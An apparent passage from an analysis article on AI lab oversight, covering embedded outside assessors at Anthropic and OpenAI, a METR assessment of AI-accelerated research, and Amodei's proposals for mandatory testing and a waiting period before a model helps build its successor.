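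OpenAI promised embedded assessors on the same day as Anthropic, which is some evidence for this argument. But the two companies' terms differ, which suggests that competitors may copy the announcement more readily than the substance. Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example, and that this encourages others to race too. If Anthropic's best practices are still inadequate, spreading them doesn't make up for the extra speed. Audit records can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on what competitors would have done without Anthropic.

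The November assessment is evidence that outside scrutiny does not always reassure people. METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, which Anthropic could quote, but its wider findings alarmed many readers. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had predicted a much smaller speed-up, said he had been seriously wrong. A company that wanted only a seal of approval would have been unwise to commission the assessment. McCandlish himself cited the report to illustrate why evaluators are a good idea.

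Amodei wants Congress to take some of these decisions away from companies. His proposals include mandatory testing by government agencies or approved third parties, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before a new model may help build its successor. Without such a law, Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether its security and alignment have improved enough to start training the next model. METR may be able to disagree publicly, but it can't stop the training run.
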